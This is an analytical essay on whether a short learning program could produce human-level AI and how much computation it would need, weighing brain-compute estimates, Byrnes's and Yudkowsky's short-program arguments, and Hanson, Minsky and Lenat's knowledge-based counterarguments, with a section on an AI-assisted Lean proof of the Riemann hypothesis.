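# Is there a short program for human-level intelligence, and how much computation must it cost?

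## What is being asked: program length, computation and human-level ability

Researchers in artificial intelligence have long disagreed about whether a short computer program could produce human-level ability, and about how little computation such a program would need. If a short program that needs little computation exists and nobody has found it yet, one good idea could make existing computers far more capable. If none exists, progress has to come from data, hardware and gradual improvement.

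There are three common views. The short-program view holds that there is a compact learning method, not yet discovered, that would run on modest hardware. The knowledge view holds that intelligence consists mostly of accumulated knowledge and evolved structure, which no short program could contain. The computation view holds that the brain already uses close to the minimum computation its abilities require. People who hold these views often misunderstand each other, because "short" can describe several different objects and "computation" can refer to several different quantities.

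### What might be short

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs that produce an output by using multiplication and addition to combine an input with many adjustable numbers called parameters. A separate piece of code, the learning algorithm, sets the parameters by starting from random values and adjusting them, example by example, to improve the outputs. The result is the trained system, which contains what the network has learned.

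The code for training a model is far smaller than the trained model itself. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has about 10^11 parameters according to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay on forecasting AI. At two bytes each, they take up about 200 gigabytes, while a person could read the code for training such a model in an afternoon. But the code can't produce the model without a huge body of text, so anyone who wants to count everything that went into GPT-3 has to add the length of the text to the length of the code, and that total is long too.

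For AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess, shogi and Go, code plus data is short even though the trained network is large. As Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, AlphaZero learned from no human games. The rules and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, yet the resulting network plays better than any person. Much of the disagreement among the three views is about whether human intelligence is more like AlphaZero or GPT-3 in this respect.

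The usual way to make "short" precise is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, illustrates it with a string that has the description "32 repetitions of '01'". In the programming language Python, `print("01"*32)` writes out all 64 digits. (For a string this small there is actually no saving: the instruction's 14 characters take up 112 bits, and the string only 64.) Ask for a million repetitions, though, and the instruction grows to 19 characters, or 152 bits, while the string grows to two million. Two million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the flips themselves. In symbols,

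K(x) = min{ℓ(p) : U(p) = x},

where U is a fixed universal computer, p a program for it, and ℓ(p) the length of p. Swapping one programming language for another changes K by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two.

No procedure computes K in general. Writing a short program for an object shows that the object is simple, but showing that an object is complex is harder. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that every formal system has a limit, and that the system cannot prove that K exceeds that limit for any particular string. Finzi and colleagues note that the limit is often no more than a few thousand bits, while the largest AI models contain terabytes of information. So even for one specific trained network, nobody can expect a proof that it lacks a very short program.

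The definition also contains no term for time. A program that finishes in a millisecond and one that would outlast the sun count as equally good if they have the same length. For AlphaZero this hides almost everything of practical interest. Rerunning the training code with the same random numbers would rebuild the same network, so the network's Kolmogorov complexity is small, but only someone willing to pay for the whole training run again could make use of the fact. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a variant that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length:

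Kt(x) = min{ℓ(p) + log time(p) : U(p) = x}.

Levin's measure penalizes running time only mildly. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the running time adds one bit, so 10^24 steps add about 80 bits, the space of ten typed characters. A program can therefore score well on the measure and still need far more computation than anyone has available. Levin search, a short procedure that runs all programs in parallel and gives the shorter ones more time, uses the same trade-off between length and running time.

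### What might be cheap

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers in a format like scientific notation. A task's total computation is measured in FLOP, and a machine's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives two machines for scale. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, performs about 4×10^17 FLOP/s, and a V100, a chip that sold for about $10,000, performs up to 10^14 FLOP/s. Running continuously at these speeds, Fugaku would take 29 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, and the V100 would take about 300 years. Estimates in this field are so rough that people mostly compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

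Running compute is the computation a finished system uses while it works, and training compute is the computation that turns a learning algorithm and data into that system. Finzi and colleagues use a standard approximation in which a language model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP to run for each token (a word or piece of a word) and about 6ND FLOP to train on D tokens. Training therefore takes about as much computation as running the finished model on 3D tokens, three times as many as it was trained on. Carlsmith gives an example from image recognition, where the ResNet-152 network uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

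Search cost is the computation or effort needed to discover the learning algorithm. In a laboratory, that means failed experiments and salaries. In nature, it means evolution, so *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* separately estimates what one brain needs to reach adult ability given the human genome and what it took to find that genome. The distinction is less clear if the genome itself carries knowledge, and *Biological Anchors* raises the worry that newborns aren't blank slates. In that case, some of what evolution did was training rather than search, and the computation that went into training a human includes some from hundreds of millions of years ago.

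A program's length does not determine its three computational requirements. A giant look-up table could answer any question immediately, but it would be extremely long. A program that plays chess by trying every possible continuation fits on a page, but it would take far too long to choose its first move.

Better algorithms also get the same result from fewer FLOP, so forecasters use the term "effective compute" for physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of current algorithms relative to those of a reference year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay, estimates that physical training computation grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.0-fold, so effective compute grows about 10.7-fold (3.6 and 3.0 are rounded).

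Multiplying like this assumes that an algorithm's advantage is the same at every scale, and it may not be. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models using the older LSTM design and the Transformer, which underlies current systems. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. A claim that an algorithm is "ten times more efficient" therefore means little unless it specifies the scale and the algorithm used for comparison.

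### What counts as human-level

One common standard for human-level ability is the typical adult, or someone somewhat more able. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar for artificial general intelligence at the breadth and depth of a well-educated adult's abilities, and scores AI systems from 0 to 100% on the kinds of tests that psychologists give people. Some people instead mean the ability to do a leading scientist's work, and others mean the ability to learn any job unaided, as a capable newcomer does.

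A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the systems of 2024 and 2025 fell short of the educated-adult standard because they were strong on tasks that called for knowledge but badly deficient in storing long-term memories. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human ability as the yardstick and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks, which is closest to the newcomer standard. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) doubts that "human-level" refers to anything definite, since people differ widely and there is no agreed set of tasks or way to add up the scores.

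For running cost, that last objection has less force than it seems to. Carlsmith cites studies in which human brains vary about twofold in size and by 10 to 50% in their number of neurons. On a scale marked in factors of ten, the typical adult and the leading scientist sit at the same point. (This holds for one person's abilities at a time. Carlsmith's estimate doesn't have to cover a "superbrain" with everyone's best skills at once.)

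Program length and training computation depend heavily on which definition of human-level ability we choose. A system that can learn any job needs a good learning algorithm, which might be short even if what it later learns is not. A system that matches a working scientist today also needs the scientist's knowledge, much of which other people produced over several centuries. Their work isn't counted in any individual's training.

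### From the brain's running cost to a lifetime's training

Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts about how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a human brain can do. The tasks are defined only by their inputs and outputs, and include solving a complex software problem within an hour and reviewing a paper for the journal *Nature* within a week.

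Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's signalling in enough detail to reproduce its performance. Carlsmith's shorter account, *How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), sets out the arithmetic. The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between them. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, about 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. If modelling the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks that this range plausibly covers learning as well, and that slower or rarer kinds of signalling add little.

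Three other methods serve mainly as checks:

- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose work a computer can roughly imitate and scales up. Image-recognition networks, compared with the visual cortex, give 10^13 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain; network models of the retina give 10^16 to 10^20.
- The limit method starts from the Landauer limit, the least energy that erasing one bit of information must cost at a given temperature. On the brain's 20 watts, an ideal computer could perform about 7×10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. This is no clean ceiling, because the brain's operations need not resemble FLOP.
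- The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information around. Two loose estimates of this kind point to 10^14 or less and to 10^16 to 3×10^17.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that the task requires more than 10^21 at under 10%. These numbers do not reflect a consensus. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and neuroscientists have had a map of their wiring since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of conditions. Participants at an earlier workshop on brain emulation leaned towards levels of detail that would require 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s, though Carlsmith suspects that the choice of participants influenced that result.

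The estimate is also of a sufficient budget, not a minimum. Carlsmith compares it to counting the bricks in an existing bridge. A builder can learn from the count how many bricks are enough, but very little about how few would do. Carlsmith finds the arguments for budgets below the mechanistic range more persuasive than those for budgets above it.

Multiplying the running cost by the length of a childhood gives a training cost. A billion seconds is about 32 years, so

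10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP.

Forecasters call this the lifetime anchor, and using Carlsmith's mechanistic range widens it to between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP. It excludes the computation evolution used to produce a brain that can learn. Forecasters' estimate of that computation, the evolution anchor, is about 10^41 FLOP.

The name "lifetime anchor" comes from a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, who gave the anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast. According to *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor*, she multiplied the estimate by about 1,000, partly because human artefacts tend to be less efficient than biological ones, and then ruled out the very lowest values. The research group Epoch AI summarises the result as a median near 10^28 FLOP. *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor* objects that the factor of 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice,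 since Carlsmith's figures already translate neurons into the operations of human-made chips.

The unadjusted figure is no longer large for a training run. Epoch AI estimates that training PaLM, a 2022 Google language model, took about 2.5×10^24 FLOP, and PaLM was not a human-level system. Either training a human-level system takes much more computation than a brain performs in a lifetime, as Cotra thought, or PaLM's training used enough computation but lacked the right algorithm.

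### Where the three views stand

Anyone who thinks the algorithm was missing still has to say how hard it would be to find. *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor* contrasts a "secret sauce", a learning algorithm that people could work out and understand, with a "Rube Goldberg machine", which is so intricate that only an automated search through a vast space of candidates could find it. People who hold the computation view mostly set that question aside, arguing that known methods keep improving as they are scaled up. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* treats the years since 2020 as evidence for the computation view, because progress came largely from more computation and the paradigm shift that some critics had expected did not happen.

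| View | Is it short? | Cheap to run? | Cheap to train? | Cheap to find? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short program | Yes, the learning algorithm is | Yes, 10^15 FLOP/s or less | Yes, around 10^24 FLOP or less | Perhaps; it takes insight more than computation |
| Knowledge and evolved structure | No, most of the ability is stored content | Yes, a brain manages it | Only for a learner that inherits the structure and the culture | No, evolution and culture took very long over it |
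| Computation | The code is, the trained system is not | Not much cheaper than a brain | No, probably far above 10^24 FLOP | Mostly found already; the rest comes with scale |

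## The case that a short and cheap program remains to be found

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known advocate of the short-program view. His main argument compares people with apes. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, and the two lineages separated only a few million years ago. Yet only people build nuclear reactors and fly to the Moon. These skills can't have evolved one at a time, because being good at orbital mechanics didn't help our ancestors leave more children. Yudkowsky infers that a small change to the brain made all these skills possible at once, so it must have improved some general ability instead of adding separate skills.

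Even if that's right, it doesn't follow that the general ability comes from a short program, or one that needs little computation. A small change to an ape's brain may be a small change to something already very complicated. If the change was mostly growth, the comparison favours the computation view, since a larger brain does more computation. The economist Robin Hanson, who has long disagreed with Yudkowsky on this question, attributes much of the human advantage to accumulated culture. Showing that the program is short would require an explanation of how the brain itself works.

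### The cortex as an existence proof

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's learning algorithms, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence". ("Foom" is slang for a sudden leap from unimpressive AI to AI far beyond human ability.) His evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Byrnes regards the whole cortex as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings. In his view, one patch of cortex ends up handling vision and another grammar largely because they receive different signals. Even if the cortex is less uniform than he thinks, he argues, the design of the whole brain has to fit into a rather small genome.

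Byrnes also gives a more concrete version of the ape argument. Eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and a person can learn to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot much better within a few hours of practice, without a new research project. Byrnes expects that AI will eventually work the same way, with one design that figures out each new job for itself.

In an earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes allows that human intelligence depends on some finely tuned detail, but not necessarily more than a small team of programmers could work out by trial and error. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* similarly takes "simple(ish)" to mean that the missing core needn't be any shorter than the main ingredients of today's language models, each of which takes a paragraph or a page to describe.

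The cortex proves that human-level learning is possible with no more computation than a brain uses. Whether it also proves that something important remains undiscovered depends on how much of its method researchers already know. Byrnes points out that dozens of theories of the cortex contradict one another, and that a correct and complete theory would run on a computer and do everything a real cortex does. The existing simulations are toy models. But an incomplete theory can still contain most of what matters. The researcher Beren Millidge, quoted in another comment on the essay, thinks machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex".

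Alexander (2026) asks in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* how far back the new design would have to branch off from language models. Neural networks date from the 1950s, modern deep learning from about 2010 and the Transformer from 2017. Alexander expects human-level AI to still use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. If so, the undiscovered part might be an advance on the scale of the Transformer, which is much smaller than a fresh start. Byrnes expects a bigger break that yields far more ability from far less computation.

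### From synapses to one graphics card

In the 2023 essay, Byrnes estimates what such a program would need to run at human speed. The program must be able to do original science at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann. He starts from Carlsmith's count of signals crossing synapses and takes the low end at every step.

| Quantity | Carlsmith | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 to 10^15 | about 10^14 |
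| Signals per synapse per second | 0.1 to 1 | nearer 0.1 |
| Signals per second, whole brain | 10^13 to 10^15 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| FLOP per signal | 1 to 100 | about 1 |
| FLOP/s, whole brain | 10^13 to 10^17 | 10^13 to 10^14 |

Byrnes traces the higher synapse count to an unexplained number in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram. He cites a model of cortical neurons to support counting one operation per signal, and describes the computation in that model as "basically just some ANDs and ORs".

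Byrnes calls even 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound, because it is the computation needed to imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which is slower by orders of magnitude. Byrnes guesses that programmers who understood the brain's algorithm could reduce the computation by a factor of about 100 by writing it directly for silicon, though he says he is giving no justification for the number. In 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 video game console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A perfectly faithful emulator struggled to keep up on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster, while good-enough emulators had run on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. The computation needed to copy a machine can therefore be a poor estimate of the computation needed to do what it does.

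The comparison machine is a gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, which performs 8.3×10^13 FLOP/s, roughly matching the 10^14 bound. Byrnes then uses GPT-3 to estimate how much memory is needed. He supposes that at least 10% of the cortex mainly stores the kind of information GPT-3 stores, such as vocabulary and celebrity gossip. GPT-3 would compress to perhaps 100 gigabytes, and he guesses that it holds 100 times as much of this information as any person, so a person would hold about 10^10 bits. Scaling from a tenth of the cortex to the whole gives 10^11 bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes. As a check, storing 100 bits every second for 25 years comes to about 8×10^10 bits.

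That is only a thousandth of a bit for each synapse. Byrnes finds this believable because synapses compute as well as store information, so the brain may need a thousand synapses for a piece of knowledge that it uses in a thousand different calculations. The weakest part of the estimate is the guess about how much more GPT-3 knows than a person. One commenter objected that this guess assumes the answer, since the dispute is about how much capacity human-level language takes.

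In June 2024 Byrnes loosened the bound after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Their text alone might compress to about 3 gigabytes, and Peek also knew phone books. Byrnes now felt comfortable only with 100 gigabytes, or about 10^12 bits, and said that the change made little difference to his conclusion. It makes some difference to the hardware, because 100 gigabytes do not fit into the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, while 10 gigabytes do and the card can read through them 100 times a second.

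Byrnes put the chance that one such PC is enough at 75%. One commenter objected that graphics cards reach their top speed only on dense grids of numbers, while the brain's connections are sparse. By the commenter's estimate, a synapse-by-synapse model would therefore need something like 10^17 FLOP/s and, because of memory traffic, about 100 cards. The researcher Jacob Cannell arrives at about 1,000 cards for training, also because of memory, and his criticism led Byrnes to lower his odds a little. Part of that criticism, as Byrnes understood it, is that storing the brain's knowledge in fewer bits means every use of it takes more computation.

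In response, Byrnes estimates that one pass forwards and backwards through GPT-3 takes about 3×10^11 FLOP, while the language-related tenth of the cortex would use 3×10^12 in the 0.3 seconds that a thought might take. So GPT-3, the more compact of the two, seems to need less computation per thought, which is the opposite of what the criticism implies. But the standard approximation of 6 FLOP per parameter puts the pass nearer 10^12, which reduces the advantage from tenfold to threefold. I doubt that anyone can match passes to thoughts precisely enough to establish either figure.

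### Training on the same card

In his 2025 forecast, Byrnes goes further and says that one consumer graphics card would be enough to train human-level AI from scratch as well as to run it. He notes that raising an engineer to age 20 takes only about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of the engineer's work. For AI systems, he quotes Holden Karnofsky's estimate that training takes several hundred million times as much computation as a year of running. Byrnes can't fully explain the gap and mostly attributes it to differences between the algorithms.

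He also forecasts that training will take 1,000 times less computation than developers were using for language models in 2022. If PaLM, at 2.5×10^24 FLOP, is representative of those models, that means 2.5×10^21 FLOP, which an RTX 4090 at full speed would perform in just under a year. Twenty years of a brain at 10^14 FLOP/s come to about 6×10^22 FLOP, or 24 years on the same card. So the training forecast doesn't follow from the 10^14 figure. It requires about 25 times less computation, either because the program learns from less experience than a child or because the factor of 100 that Byrnes left unjustified is real.

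### How small could the computer be?

Yudkowsky makes far more extreme claims about hardware. In a discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which Byrnes quotes, he said that a superintelligence could probably run human-equivalent intelligence at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, perhaps with poorer fine motor control. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity, given a hundred or a thousand years, reduced the hardware needed to about a home computer from 1995. Both remarks concern the computation needed to run a program found after an enormous search, not the first human-level program or the computation needed to train it.

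Byrnes knows of no written justification for either claim. A 286 executes at most a few million instructions a second, so Yudkowsky's remark implies that human-level intelligence needs some ten million times less computation than the 10^14 operations a second that Byrnes calls conservative. Byrnes expects no such gap. He thinks that dropping functions irrelevant to science, such as smell, would perhaps halve the computation, and when people propose cleverer designs, he usually finds that the brain already uses the same idea or a better one.

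Some evidence supports Yudkowsky's side of that disagreement. The researcher Paul Christiano has said that superhuman chess takes a "brain" much smaller than an insect's. Byrnes finds this plausible because an AlphaZero-style chess network has under 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses. People didn't evolve to play chess or to do science. Christiano thinks it conceivable that a mind no smarter than a crow but built for science would outdo humans at it, though he adds that science clearly makes better use of a human brain than chess does.

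Byrnes reports a commenter's objection that a 286 is too slow for real-time vision, which needs at least a few operations for every pixel of every frame. A modest video feed of 640 by 480 pixels at 30 frames a second delivers about 9 million pixels a second, more than the number of instructions a 286 can execute in that time. But at 100 by 100 pixels and 10 frames a second, the chip could execute about twenty instructions per pixel, and a system that reviews papers doesn't need to process video at all.

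Byrnes's own objection is harder to answer. A 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, about 1.3×10^8 bits, which is roughly 1/750 of his original bound on what an adult knows. He suspects that the world is too complicated for 16 megabytes of knowledge to be enough, and that the chip is too slow to work out missing facts whenever it needs them. The objection applies almost unchanged to the 1995 machine, since home computers that year typically had 8 or 16 megabytes of memory. But it applies only to the trained system, since the learning algorithm could fit into 16 megabytes many times over.

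### Why nobody has found it yet

Byrnes responds to the objection, which he associates with Christiano, that if such a program existed and were worth trillions of dollars, someone should have found it by now. He partly agrees, granting that technologies with huge profit potential rarely appear in one jump, many years after they first became possible. But he offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and, in science, Judea Pearl's simple framework for reasoning about cause and effect, which arrived after decades of confusion.

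Byrnes also used the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its predicted value. The conjecture was still open when Byrnes wrote in June 2025, despite a $1 million prize. He argued that this difficulty doesn't mean the proof must be extraordinarily intricate, because many proofs that are elegant in hindsight took a lot of work to discover.

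Seventeen months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a generalized version of it with the company's AI model Claude. The proof consists of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, according to Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Rubinstein's checks found no errors, and neither did Sutherland's (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge published no readable paper. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a written version is about 60,000 pages long, and Alpöge was joking when he gave a figure of more than 250,000.

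The length is misleading, because most of the code builds background theory that nobody had yet written in Lean. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of it. Volunteers who tried to delete unused code could remove at most about 8%, and their trimmed version never compiled. Then, five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter. Rubinstein's checks of that version succeeded too. (Both versions also rely on Lean's existing library of mathematics, so even 76,000 lines is a length relative to what the library already contains.)

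The proof is still intricate. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components and finds the difficulty in one estimate about sums over primes, which draws on several advanced theories of modern number theory. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), thinks the argument uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. By 2 December, Holtz had a short derivation (*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, 2026), but it assumes the hard arithmetic bound. Rubinstein's own guide for human readers is 265 pages long and depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

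So Byrnes can no longer use the Riemann hypothesis as an open problem, and the known proof is not the elegant kind he had in mind. That doesn't refute him, because a known proof gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest one, just as a known program does for Kolmogorov complexity, and this limit fell 200-fold in less than a week. The proof also supports his underlying point fairly well, since 167 years of failure turned out to be poor evidence that there was nothing to find. But if the core of intelligence resembles this proof, it depends on decades of accumulated theory, and people can shorten it only after they have a long version. Someone who thinks language models are the long version could accept all of that.

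How the proof was found is more awkward for Byrnes. He had expected language models to be helpful research tools, in the same category as Google or a programming library, and not to discover the next paradigm themselves. Claude did much more than that for the proof. Alpöge chose the approach, but he says Claude far outpaced him near the end. If language models can do this in number theory, they might also find a better learning algorithm, with much less effort than the past decades of searching suggest. Byrnes had also said that he didn't much care who made the discovery, because he worries about what happens afterwards.

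He expects that part to go fast. He thinks that once a new kind of AI does anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of research might take it to superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that assumes language models keep improving, the same progress takes millions of person-years. In 2025 he guessed that human-level AI was probably 5 to 25 years away.

### The forecast about language models

Byrnes wrote in 2025 that language models would not scale to superintelligence, "not soon, not ever". As an example, he said they would never write a business plan, found a company and bring it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human intervention. He argued that people do such things without outside help, while AI systems need someone to keep assigning tasks and putting the project back on track.

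Language models have since become much more independent in mathematics. Alpöge guided Claude for months, but OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October 2026 and, as Torres notes, got most of them from a single prompt. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists more results from ten days in November, including proofs that separate major classes in algebraic complexity theory, but says that human researchers set the agenda and supply the first strategies. Proving theorems is also different from building a billion-dollar company, partly because proofs can be checked reliably and business plans can't. But a new proof of an old conjecture seems to be a clear case of "not knowing how to do a task, and then figuring it out", which Byrnes described in 2023 as the human advantage.

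He can still point to one ability, continual learning, in which a system keeps changing its own parameters while it works. He called this absolutely critical for real human-level AI, and he thinks a person who spends years building a company depends on it throughout.

In June 2026, before the Riemann proof, Byrnes repeated that he basically stood by his position but regretted describing it as a "plateau". He wrote that language models might keep improving at some things indefinitely and always remain bad at others that matter more. He compared them to chess engines, where each new version crushes the last but none is about to take over the world. This forecast is consistent with almost any success at a particular task, so it needs a list of the things language models will stay bad at. The comparison also favors his position, because a chess engine plays only one game, while the same language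 models write software and prove theorems.

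## The case that intelligence is mostly accumulated knowledge and evolved structure

Critics of the short-program view doubt that one discovery could produce human-level ability, for two different reasons. Robin Hanson and the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Douglas Lenat argued that ability is mostly a large stock of content, which somebody has to build up piece by piece. Eric Baum, a physicist who turned to computer science, thought the program behind the mind is compact, but that finding it took an enormous search, which engineers can't repeat without a great deal of computation.

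### How "chunky" are the missing insights?

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) contains Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 blog posts and 2011 live debate about whether a single AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. Hanson thought the answer depended on how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into thinking are, meaning how much general ability one insight adds. A team with a big enough insight could build an AI that starts out knowing almost nothing and within weeks knows more than everyone else put together, but if insights are small, no team gets far ahead.

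In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a 2011 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson explained why he expected small insights. Research on innovation finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements. Innovations that help with a wide range of things are rarer and usually need many small ones to support them, and an insight that improved all thinking at once would have the widest range of all. Hanson added that older AI researchers usually recognize a proposed new architecture (the general design of a system, as opposed to what it knows) as a rearrangement of earlier ones.

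One of Hanson's examples was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to use better computer tools to build still better ones. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the tools never made his team radically more productive. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, since useful tools also require thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

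In 2010 Hanson compared minds to cities. Land in and around New York was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because people want to be near the other people there, yet nobody understands at a deep level why the city works so well. Hanson didn't expect a brilliant theorist to design a vastly better city from scratch, because a good city depends on getting many details right, and he thought the same of minds. But the details of a mind may not need a designer. For AlphaZero, a short program found the details of good chess by playing, so nobody at DeepMind had to work them out.

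Yudkowsky offered six reasons for expecting big insights. One was that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests a general property that some people have more of. Hanson replied that brain chemistry, or marriage between people with different talents, could produce the same pattern without any difference in design. Yudkowsky also pointed to the many known errors in human reasoning. Hanson thought these came mostly from trading accuracy for speed, so more computing power would reduce them without any new insight.

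### What people learn from each other

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about why humans can do so much more than chimpanzees. Yudkowsky infers from the short evolutionary distance between the two species that a small change to the brain improved some general ability. Hanson attributes the difference to culture. Chimpanzees have some culture too, but he thinks culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough of it. Language let our ancestors pass on skills more precisely, and free hands and wider ranges gave them more use for those skills. A modest change to the brain could then have had enormous effects without making any individual much better at thinking.

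As evidence, Hanson notes that the first humans couldn't immediately support a larger population than before, but the population they could support began to grow faster. He sees the same pattern in the farming and industrial revolutions, and thinks that in all three cases people had found better ways to spread innovations.

Yudkowsky replied that other species had millions of years longer to develop useful content and developed almost none, because they lacked the architecture. Hanson then imagined a group of people with better-designed brains living in a forest, cut off from everyone else's knowledge, and thought ordinary people would still outcompete them. Both points seem right to me, and they're compatible. Learning physics takes both a brain capable of it, which chimpanzees lack, and other people to learn from.

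If people owe most of their abilities to what others teach them, the trained mind is long, but the learning algorithm that absorbs the teaching could still be short. The culture argument is therefore stronger against low estimates of training computation than against a short program. The lifetime anchor, 10^24 FLOP, includes one brain's activity but not the thinking that produced what that person learned at school. Roughly 10^11 people have lived. At 10^24 FLOP each, their brains performed about 10^35 FLOP, although many of them died young and only a small part of the total went into anything that later generations inherited.

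### No single trick

Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, made a stronger claim, about the mind's design as well as its contents. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he asked what magical trick makes people intelligent and answered, "The trick is that there is no trick." He described the mind as a huge collection of simple, specialized processes.

Hanson has a similar view. In a later post on Overcoming Bias, he defines intelligence as average ability across many mental tasks, a definition that doesn't require any single thing to produce it. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, published by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, he says that even insects owe their intelligence largely to doing many small things reliably in complicated surroundings. According to AI Impacts' summary, he thinks the key to intelligence is having many tools that are each less than fully general.

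Lenat reached his version of this view by building programs meant to make discoveries on their own. His Automated Mathematician of 1976 began with 115 concepts and about 250 rules of thumb. It rediscovered prime numbers but then stopped finding anything interesting. Wolfram (2023) recounts in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that its successor, EURISKO, also had rules of thumb for inventing new ones. EURISKO improved some of its own rules, but that process stalled too.

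Lenat concluded that these programs learned slowly because they contained so little knowledge. "Learning occurs at the fringe of what one already knows," Lenat (1995) wrote, which means that a program with very little knowledge can learn only a little at a time. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to enter common sense by hand, starting with about a million statements, until the program would contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading.

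Lenat and Marcus (2023) explain in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* how Cyc's staff decided what knowledge to enter. They looked for places where a writer relies on the reader's common sense, as in "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Readers know that the wet head belongs to the horse. If "head" is changed to "roof", they know that the wet roof belongs to the barn. The staff would take the facts behind these inferences, that horses have heads and barns have roofs, generalize each as far as it stayed true by default, for example to "animals have heads", and enter the result.

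Without generalizing, Cyc's staff would have had to write about 100 million statements to distinguish every pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living things, such as a moose and a mouse. Instead, they connected Cyc to the standard biological classification and added a single rule, that two groups don't overlap unless one is part of the other. So a good deal of common sense does have a short description, once somebody has noticed the pattern.

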